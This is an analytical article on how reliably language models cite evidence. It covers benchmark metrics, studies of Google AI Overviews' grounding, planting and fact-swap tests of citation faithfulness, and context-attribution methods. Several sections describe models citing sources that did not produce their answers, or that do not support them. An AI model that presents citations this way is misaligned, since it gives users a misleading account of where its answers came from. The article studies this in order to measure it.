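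*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies documents that contain a contradiction, which a model has to detect and trace to the sentences responsible. The paper separates the share of cases with both the answer and the evidence right into two factors, the share of right answers and the share of those answers with right evidence. Their product is 80% × 87.5% = 70% for System A and 80% × 62.5% = 50% for System B. Both systems give the same share of right answers, so System B scores lower because it more often gives wrong evidence for them. The paper also measures the precision of the evidence, because a model could otherwise succeed by returning every sentence in the document.

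### When most of the claims are sound

When unsupported claims are rare, even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that a checker catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right. If 500 of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag 400 unsupported claims and 50 supported ones, and about 89% of its flags would be right.

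The error rates that Verma measured give similar results. Suppose all 50 unsupported claims had citations to the wrong page of a court opinion. GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which caught 59.8% of such errors and flagged 13.1% of valid citations, would raise about 154 flags, 30 of them correct. Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 36.5% and flagged 4.1%, would raise about 57 flags, 18 of them correct, and miss the other 32 errors. A person would need to review the flags from either model.

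False alarms also distort published rates. The checker in the first example would report that 13.5% of claims are unsupported, when the true figure is 5%. If its error rates are known, one can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate)/(catch rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected value here is (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05. The correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new material.

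*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific literature. The checkers classed from about 3% to 18% of citations as unsupported, and much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting sound citations. They also disagreed about which citations were at fault. Among three of the checkers, when one flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time. Shortening the sources to save computation makes checking less reliable, because it may remove the supporting passage.

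Goo and colleagues propose choosing in advance what share of unsupported citations the checker must catch. The user collects n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, ranks them by the checker's support score from lowest to highest, and takes the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the share of unsupported citations the user is willing to miss and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 10%, k is 90, so the checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among theirs. The chance of catching it is therefore at least 90%.

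The guarantee depends on that resemblance. Goo and colleagues set a 90% threshold using passages picked from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to reject. That threshold caught only 37% of a harder set of unsupported claims labelled by people. Labelling examples from the intended use restores the guarantee but requires a higher threshold, so the checker flags more sound citations for people to review.

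## How often does a correct answer come with the wrong evidence?

In published tests, the share of correct answers with wrong or inadequate evidence ranges from less than a quarter for the best model to more than 70% for another. The range is due partly to differences between models and partly to differences in how precisely a model has to point to its evidence and what the researchers accept as support.

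### Early measurements

One early study used multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two or more facts. For example, a user might ask which country a film's director comes from. If the model names the wrong director, but that person comes from the same country as the real one, the final answer is still correct. In *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers Using Evidence Information of Multi-hop QA Datasets*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) call such answers spurious and find that as many as 31% of the correct answers in their tests rested on wrong knowledge. The evidence here is a set of intermediate facts rather than a cited passage, so a reader has to look those facts up to notice the error.

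In *Where am I?*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral long Wikipedia extracts in numbered paragraphs. They asked each model to answer a question and give the number of the paragraph that supported its answer. When asked who sings the original "Jingle Bell Rock", a model correctly answered Bobby Helms but chose paragraph 1, which begins with a 1983 version by Hall & Oates. The expected choice was paragraph 7, which names Helms as the first to release the song.

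These are the results for GPT-3.5 when the supporting paragraph came last, after other paragraphs on the same subject, as percentages of all questions:

| | Right paragraph | Wrong paragraph | No paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 25% | 15% | 3% |
| Wrong answer | 25% | 23% | 9% |

The model answered 43% of the questions correctly, but about a third of those correct answers (15% of all questions) came with the wrong paragraph. A wrong answer with the right paragraph was even more common. When Koo and colleagues told the model to reason step by step, it answered slightly more questions correctly, but the share of all questions with a correct answer and the wrong paragraph rose to 21%.

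They chose this arrangement for closer study because it produced the most correct answers with wrong paragraphs. When they surrounded the supporting paragraph with unrelated text, every correct answer came with the right paragraph, but GPT-3.5 answered only 13% of the questions correctly.

The answer key also lists only one paragraph per question, which can make sound evidence look wrong. In the "Jingle Bell Rock" example, paragraph 1 later mentions "Helms' original version", so a reader might reasonably accept that paragraph as support.

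### Finding evidence in long documents

Ma and colleagues published CiteVQA in May 2026. It has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs averaging 40.6 pages. About half of the questions come with more than one document. The model receives the pages, answers the question and marks its evidence with boxes, each given as a page number and four coordinates. A box should enclose a whole page element, such as a paragraph, table or figure.

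To build the test, Ma and colleagues used software to divide each PDF into elements. A language model then grouped related elements into packages of evidence, and another step turned each package into a question and answer. The researchers discarded questions that a model could answer without seeing the documents.

They then hid the elements of each package one at a time and had a strong model try the question again. If it could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the hidden element "crucial". In the invented trial report, if the sentence "In total, 198 patients completed the trial" were hidden, the model could not correctly answer how many patients completed the trial. Hiding the enrolment sentence would make no difference, so only the completion sentence would be crucial.

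This method can miss evidence that appears twice. If an abstract and a table in the same package both gave the completion figure, the model could still answer with either one hidden, so neither would count as crucial. Ma and colleagues dropped questions that had no crucial element, so the test favours questions whose evidence is hard to replace. Human experts reviewed 200 sampled questions and rated the quality of the crucial evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

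The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, is the share of questions for which

answer grade ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A language model grades the answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. It also grades relevance from 0 to 5, based on how well the boxes' contents support the answer. Recall is the share of crucial elements that the tested model's boxes match. A box matches an element if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover, so a box the same size as the element must overlap at least two-thirds of it.

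A model that finds one of a question's two crucial elements has a recall of 0.5, which is too low, while finding two of three gives 0.67, which is enough. A model with low recall can still earn credit through the relevance grade, for example by citing a passage that supports the answer but isn't among the labelled elements.

Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. These are some of their results:

| Model | Average answer grade (scaled to 100) | Strict Attributed Accuracy | Pages with crucial evidence that the model cited |
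|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.2 | 47.0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus are almost equal when judged on answers alone, with GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, but their strict scores are far apart. Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest strict score of any open model, at 22.5%.

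In one example, a user asked for the hourly rates of two roles if a contract is extended for five optional years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but the box it gave as its citation marked a different price table, which lists $145. Anyone who checked the citation would probably conclude that the correct answer was wrong.

Evidence spread over several documents was harder to cite. GPT-5.4's strict score was 61.7% when the evidence came from one document and 55.1% when it came from more than one, while Qwen3.6-Plus's score fell from 20.2% to 9.8%. Layout also affected scores. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview scored 85.0% on academic and technical documents, but no model scored above 63.3% on newspapers, magazines and similar publications.

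### What the gap between the scores means

The answer score is an average grade, while the strict score is a share of questions. Subtracting the strict score from the answer score, which would give 28% for GPT-5.4, therefore doesn't measure the share of correct answers with wrong evidence. For example, a model that received a 4 for every answer would average only 80 out of 100, although all its answers would count as correct.

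The average does set a minimum for the number of correct answers. Assuming whole-number grades, the share of correct answers is lowest if every correct answer gets a 5 and every other answer gets a 3. For an average of A out of 100, that share is

(A/20 − 3)/2

For Qwen3.6-Plus, the minimum share of correct answers is (4.295 − 3)/2, or about 65%. Only 17.5% of its answers were correct and had adequate evidence, so at least 73% of its correct answers lacked such evidence, rising to 82.5% if all its answers were correct. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives a range of 13% to 41%. For Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, at most 24% of correct answers lacked adequate evidence, and the average grade sets no useful minimum.

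### Whether the test measures skill at drawing boxes

A model might find the right paragraph but draw its box badly. To see how often this happened, Ma and colleagues sorted the failures into wrong answers, wrong pages, wrong elements and imprecise boxes. Imprecise boxes made up only 1.0–5.0% of each model's failures, wrong pages and wrong elements together made up 34.8–51.7%, and wrong answers made up the rest. Even if one model had both the highest share of imprecise boxes and the lowest share of wrong pages and elements, imprecise boxes would explain only about 13% of the failures in which its answer was correct.

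These ranges apparently leave out Qwen3.6-Plus, the model with the widest gap in the table. Its average grade implies that at least 57% of its failures were correct answers, which is slightly above the ranges.

The breakdown also doesn't fully answer the objection, because it can't distinguish choosing the wrong passage from giving the wrong coordinates for the right one. A box on the right page counts as a wrong element if it has almost no overlap with the crucial evidence, even if it encloses only blank space. In another of Ma and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes enclosed blank space or cut off part of the evidence. The model may have found the right passage and misplaced the boxes.

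Image resolution affects the boxes much more than the answers. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels in each page image, Qwen3-VL-235B's strict score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, while its average answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. In the main test, the Gemini models received the PDF files directly and most open models received reduced images, so some of the gap between them comes from the input. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus both received full-size images, so image size can't explain the difference between those two.

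Page numbers are a useful check because a model can give the right page without drawing an accurate box. On average, Qwen3.6-Plus cited only half of the pages with crucial evidence, so inaccurate boxes can't be its only problem, although the figure also counts cases where it gave no box. Gemini-2.5-Pro cited 90.3% of these pages but had a strict score of only 47.0%. Someone willing to read the whole page would probably find its citations more useful than they'd expect from that score.

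### Finding evidence on a single page

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues tested 16 open models on *DocAttriBench*, a benchmark published in September 2026. Each of its 10,535 questions is about one page, so the models didn't have to search through a long document. The researchers kept only questions for which they could identify a single supporting element.

They also found the evidence by hiding parts of the page, but they did not wait for a model to get the answer wrong. They measured how much less probable the correct answer became. The score for a region is

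Δ = log(perplexity with the region hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the words of the answer. A region scores 0.1 if hiding it makes each token of the answer about 10% less probable on average. The region with the highest score becomes the evidence if it scores at least 0.1 and leads the next region by a similar margin.

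This method identifies the region that helps a particular model predict the answer, which may not be the one a person would cite. De Grandis and colleagues therefore had three people mark the evidence in samples from each source. After filtering, the automatic labels matched the human labels more than 95% of the time on some sources, but less often on others. In 88.9% of 1,600 examples, hiding the chosen region also made the answer less probable under a second model.

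The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered about 64% of questions correctly on average, but got both the answer and the box right on only about a quarter of them. So roughly 60% of its correct answers lacked an accurate box. It had a strict score of 17.3% on CiteVQA. The scoring rules differ, but the model evidently has difficulty with more than finding the right page.

De Grandis and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer and asked only for the box. Qwen3-VL-32B's average box score rose from about 40% to 47%, so having to answer at the same time explains only a small part of the problem.

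Training made a much larger difference. After 24 hours of training on examples from the benchmark's separate training set, Qwen3-VL-8B gave both a correct answer and an accurate box 37.0% of the time, up from 9.4%. Its answer accuracy stayed close to 59%, so the share of its correct answers with an accurate box rose from about one in six to about six in ten.

This suggests that low scores partly reflect a lack of practice at pointing, including at following the benchmark's rules about where a box should begin and end, which gives some support to the objection about drawing boxes. But De Grandis and colleagues tested only open models with at most 38 billion parameters, so their results don't show how commercial models would do.

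### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries, with links to sources, that Google displays above its search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested them in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newspaper's article, republished as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported in April 2026 that the share of correct answers had risen from 85% to 91%. Among correct answers, the share whose linked pages did not completely support the information rose from 37% to 56% over the same period.

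Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA into Google, captured each AI Overview and collected the text of its sources (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). It used GPT-5 to compare each overview's answer with SimpleQA's reference answer, then used its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the sources supported each claim in the overview.

The newspaper gives 4,326 as the number of searches in each round, but the comparison of evidence covers far fewer. Many links to web pages highlight a particular passage, and Oumi used only overviews in which every link did so and it could find every passage. Just 158 questions met these conditions in both rounds:

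| Result | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answer, all claims supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |

The 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all answers, not of correct ones as the newspaper reported. Among correct answers, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to 60%. This 18-point rise is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 158 questions. In a larger set of results for Gemini 3, a similar share of correct overviews contained unsupported claims (842 of 1,472, or 57%).

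Oumi counts an overview as ungrounded if any of its claims lacks support, even if the sources fully support the answer to the user's question. For example, an overview would be ungrounded if it correctly said when a museum opened and linked to a page that confirms the date, but added an unsupported detail about the building. The 60% is therefore an upper limit on how often the sources failed to support a correct answer itself, assuming the checker's judgments were right.

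Oumi also compared each claim with the highlighted passages rather than the full pages, so a claim confirmed elsewhere on the page would count as unsupported. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use text outside these passages. If Google changed how it selects the passages when it introduced Gemini 3, the ungrounded share could have risen even if the pages were no worse as sources.

In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objected that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google made. Errors in SimpleQA's reference answers mainly affect the 91% figure. They have little effect on the evidence results,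 because the support check compares claims with sources rather than with the reference answers.

The objection about the choice of questions is stronger. SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong when OpenAI was assembling the benchmark (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). Ordinary searches are probably easier, and their answers may be easier to support.

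The use of an AI checker is also a reasonable concern. Oumi reports that a check by hand found few errors, but that check covered only 25 correct overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found that an earlier, public version of the checker agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the checker rejected a statement that people considered supported. If the newer version has the same tendency, Oumi's figures are too high.

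Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools for building models like HallOumi++, and Webb's account of the study promotes them. HallOumi++ was not public when Webb wrote, so outsiders could not repeat the measurement with the same checker. An independent study would be more valuable for these reasons, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

### One claim in nine

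Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did such a study in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and reported a much lower headline figure, with 11.0% of claims unsupported by the cited pages. They entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and obtained 7,583 overviews. They then used Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

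Most of the unsupported claims were missing from the sources rather than contradicted by them:

| Relation to the cited pages | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS, a ticket site that no cited page mentions. |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a cited page says it will only loop around it. |
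| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, although one cited page says 2023. |

Xu and colleagues' 11% counts individual unsupported claims, while Oumi's 56% counts whole overviews with at least one unsupported claim. With about 13 claims per overview, an 11% rate per claim would mean that about 78% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim if the errors were spread at random, and fewer if they clustered.

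The unit of count does not explain the whole difference, because Oumi also published a rate per claim:

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | SimpleQA questions | Trending searches |
| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Average claims per overview | 3 | 13 |
| Text used to check claims | Passages highlighted by the links | Full text of the cited pages |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |

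Even per claim, Oumi's rate is three times as high. One likely reason is the use of full pages, which have more text that could support a claim. Trending topics may also be easier to source than SimpleQA's obscure facts, although they are not typical searches either. More than a third of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about sport. No one has run both checking methods on the same overviews, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

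Xu and colleagues could not read Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, so a claim supported only by a page on one of them would count as unsupported. This could raise their rate of unsupported claims. They also checked each claim against all the pages cited in the overview together, which could lower the rate because a claim linked to the wrong page could still pass.

Xu and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true, so their 11% covers every claim in the overviews, not just the correct ones.

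## Did the model use the source it cites?

A correct citation doesn't show that the model used the source, because the model may have attached the citation to an answer it had learned in training. To test this, researchers change what the model reads and check whether its answer or citation changes. These tests show that a few copied words can be enough to make a model cite a source, but they provide much less evidence about where the answer came from.

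Wallat and colleagues distinguish four cases in which a model correctly answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. In the first three, the model receives one document that says Berlin is the capital and another that says Bonn no longer is. In the fourth, one of the documents wrongly names Bonn as the capital.

| Where the answer came from | Document cited | Correct citation? | Faithful citation? |
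|---|---|---|---|
| The document naming Berlin | The document naming Berlin | Yes | Yes |
| The documents, including the one about Bonn's former status | The one about Bonn's former status | No | No |
| Memory | The document naming Berlin | Yes | No |
| Memory | A document that doesn't name Berlin | No | No |

The second citation is unfaithful even though the model used the document, because the document doesn't support the claim.

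Wallat and colleagues' definition of citation faithfulness suggests two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer another way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. They ran only the second test, because they thought the first would require understanding better how a model works internally.

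### The planting test

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions were 1,444 real user queries from Natural Questions (NQ), which Wikipedia pages can answer. For each question, the model received five short Wikipedia passages. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers and marks which words each citation covers. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
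2. The researchers copy the cited words into a passage that the model did not cite for them. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same words. In this example, it cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

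They planted words in three kinds of passage and discarded cases in which the second answer did not repeat the cited words:

| Passage that received the words | Tests | Words repeated | Altered passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

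Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, and it doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The figure is 39% if the discarded cases are included.

They also checked whether the altered passages could have supplied the answers. In the 273 cases in the second row, the model produced the original statement 57 times when given only the altered passage, and 111 times when given all the passages it had first cited. Most of the altered passages therefore probably did not contain the full claim, but the check is noisy because the model usually failed to repeat its statement even with its original evidence.

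### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to choose between passages. They planted the four consecutive words from each sentence that had the most characters.

When researchers asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

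Their main improvement was a control without planted words. They compare how often the model cites the passage in each condition:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picked the most likely next word, so it would repeat its original answer. These are the results for such passages:

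| Dataset | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia and RAGTruth uses other web pages. RAGTruth's answers are also longer, so it is unclear which difference explains its low rate.

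The control had little effect for passages from unrelated questions. Without planted words, the models in the study cited such passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

For passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the control reversed the result. Khan and Bhuyan first counted any citation of the altered passage in the new answer, which gave rates of 79–90%. Without planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. By this count, planting the words made citations 10 to 21 percentage points less common. When they counted only citations for the sentence that had supplied the words, the attributable rate was 11–20%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

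This does not overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage, because they counted only citations for the planted words. But the two studies' results for relevant, uncited passages still differ widely on NQ, at 57% and 14%. Command R+ could cite the altered passage and keep its other citations, whereas Qwen had to drop one to cite it. The studies also planted different words, and Khan and Bhuyan kept answers that did not repeat them. Nobody has tested how much each difference affects the results.

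### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had made by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search for information before answering. The training rewarded all three for correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the agents was rewarded for accurate citations.

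| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was detectably more faithful than the base model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but only the 3-point difference on RAGTruth is unlikely to be due to chance.

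The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. That is half the base model's rate on NQ, so the study might have missed even a fairly large improvement there.

The agents also worked in an unfamiliar setting. Khan and Bhuyan switched off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but prevented the agents from looking for better evidence. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore may not apply to citations the agents produce when they search for themselves.

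### What a moved citation shows

If a citation moves to planted words, the model's choice of citation is sensitive to word overlap, but its first answer didn't necessarily come from memory. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the article about him and then chosen its citation by matching words. Its first citation would then be faithful and its second wrong, even though memory played no part. A model that answers from memory could also pass the test every time if it chose its citations by meaning.

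Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, that a model told to answer only from the passages may be following that instruction when it cites a passage containing the added words. This is plausible in the Ledger example, where a passage about the Joker now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". They did not check by hand how often this might explain a moved citation.

Some evidence also suggests that models usually rely on the supplied text rather than their memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to classify answers by their origin. When memory and the text were each enough to answer the question, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the text.

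A more direct test for memory is to change a fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) asked models questions, picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. They classed the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it gave the original.

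Qwen2.5-7B followed altered passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967. But when altered passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it gave the original date, 1037, and still cited two of them. Counting answers that kept the original fact as coming from memory, 1.2–15.7% of classifiable answers did so across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the four larger models, 89–100% of those answers still included a citation.

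The test has to remove every trace of the original number. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model might normally rely on the passages and use its memory only when they look wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence. The result doesn't establish whether the original answer came from the passages or the model's memory when the two agreed.

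An entailment model that checked whether the cited passage supported the answer did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of answer. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation applies to ordinary post-rationalization, where the cited passage does support the answer, but it doesn't fit their own experiment, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory and a good checker should have detected the contradiction.

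### Removing parts of the context

Another approach is to remove a source from the model's input and measure how much less probable its answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this contributive attribution in *ContextCite*, because it looks for the sources that caused a statement. Most citation checks are corroborative: they look for sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, a contributive method can identify that sentence even though it doesn't support the answer.

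The simplest version removes one source at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of source i as

score of i = ln p(answer | question, all sources) − ln p(answer | question, all sources except i)

where p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer, but the researchers need access to its probabilities.

Suppose a model reads the invented trial report and answers that 198 patients completed the trial. The table gives invented probabilities for that answer, with scores in brackets, for two versions of the report. In the second version, the abstract repeats the completion figure.

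| Removed | Completion figure appears once | Completion figure appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Enrolment sentence | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.88 (0.02) |
| Completion sentence | 0.09 (2.30) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Copy in the abstract | – | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Completion sentence and copy | – | 0.09 (2.30) |

In the first version, removing the completion sentence makes the answer ten times less probable, so that sentence scores ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model had quoted the enrolment sentence as its evidence, we could tell from the scores that its answer depended on a different sentence.

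Removing sources one at a time requires one run of the model for each source, plus one with all sources included. *AttriBoT* reports a more than 300-fold speed-up from reusing earlier computations, testing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and substituting a smaller model for the original.

ContextCite removes random sets of sources instead. It records the answer's probability p after each removal, converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a linear formula that predicts this value from the sources that remain. Each source's weight in the formula is its score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

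Later methods try to reduce the computation further. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier word, to predict the effects of removing sources. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs it takes to approximate the scores for all sources.

### When a fact appears more than once

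The second version of the trial report gives the completion figure twice. Removing one copy at a time makes each appear unimportant, because the model can use the other. The enrolment sentence scores higher than either copy. Only removing both copies shows that the answer depends on the figure.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long PDFs. They covered the evidence that annotators had marked for an answer, then covered every copy they had found of the same fact. Across four models, 41–56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86% stayed correct after the first step and 31% after the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers deliberately chose documents with copies.

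These copies are fairly common. In an independent sample of questions about long documents, 19.5% had a copy outside the marked evidence. Such copies also affect benchmarks that label evidence by hiding parts of a document.

Attribution methods differ in how they credit repeated facts. ContextCite tends to split the credit among the copies. In the trial example, one copy affects the answer only when the other is missing, which happens in half of the random sets, so each copy receives about half the weight a single sentence would. Yuan and colleagues found that the marked evidence received about a third of its usual score when copies were present, while all the copies together received about as much as a single source normally would.

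*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also splits the credit among retrieved documents, using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A document's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. If two documents are identical, whichever is added first receives the credit, so each receives half on average.

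Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score that counts only information unique to a source, so that repetition doesn't make a source look more important. They argue that if two people give the same directions to a café, the first should get most of the credit and the second almost none. But their formula scores both identical sources at zero, so someone looking for the evidence behind an answer would find neither.

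Removing all the copies of a fact from the document shows whether an answer depends on that fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, it cannot show which copy the model read, so it cannot show whether a citation to one of them was faithful.

### When the model already knows the answer

A model may have memorized the information in a source, and deleting the source from the input doesn't remove that memory. If the model could have produced the number of patients who completed the trial, 198, from memory, deleting the only sentence with that figure might barely change the answer's probability, even if the model had relied on the sentence. A low score can therefore mean either that a source was irrelevant or that the model had already memorized what was in it.

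In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on some cybersecurity documents and withheld others. They then gave the models questions with passages from both groups. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, could not reliably distinguish the passages the models had trained on from the new ones.

Abbas and colleagues likewise found that ContextCite did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from an altered passage, with an AUROC of 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across the six models.

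Even that signal mainly measures what a model knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. So the fact that a model knows an answer is weak evidence that it took the answer from memory. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that inputs and outputs alone cannot show whether a citation is faithful, so they look for evidence in the model's internal components.

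## Why do the answer and the evidence come apart?

A model can answer correctly and still give the wrong evidence for at least five reasons. It may answer from memory and look for evidence afterwards. The internal process that chooses its citations may be partly separate from the one that produces its answers. It may fail to find or copy the right passage. It may have learned in training to override what a document says. The product built around the model may add links after the model finishes writing. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

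### Answering from memory

If a model had already learned how many patients completed the trial, post-rationalization could explain the mismatch. Researchers test how strongly models rely on memory by giving them documents that contradict what they learned in training.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from passages, then replaced the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model still answered Germany after reading that the US had declared war on Taiwan. One version, trained on Natural Questions, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and another, trained on questions about news, kept it up to 75% of the time. Larger models kept it more often.

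Later models follow documents much more often, including false ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions and altered the answers in the accompanying documents by varying amounts. When GPT-4o was right without the document and the document was wrong, it repeated the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When the document was right and a model's own answer was wrong, the six models kept their own answer only 4–7% of the time.

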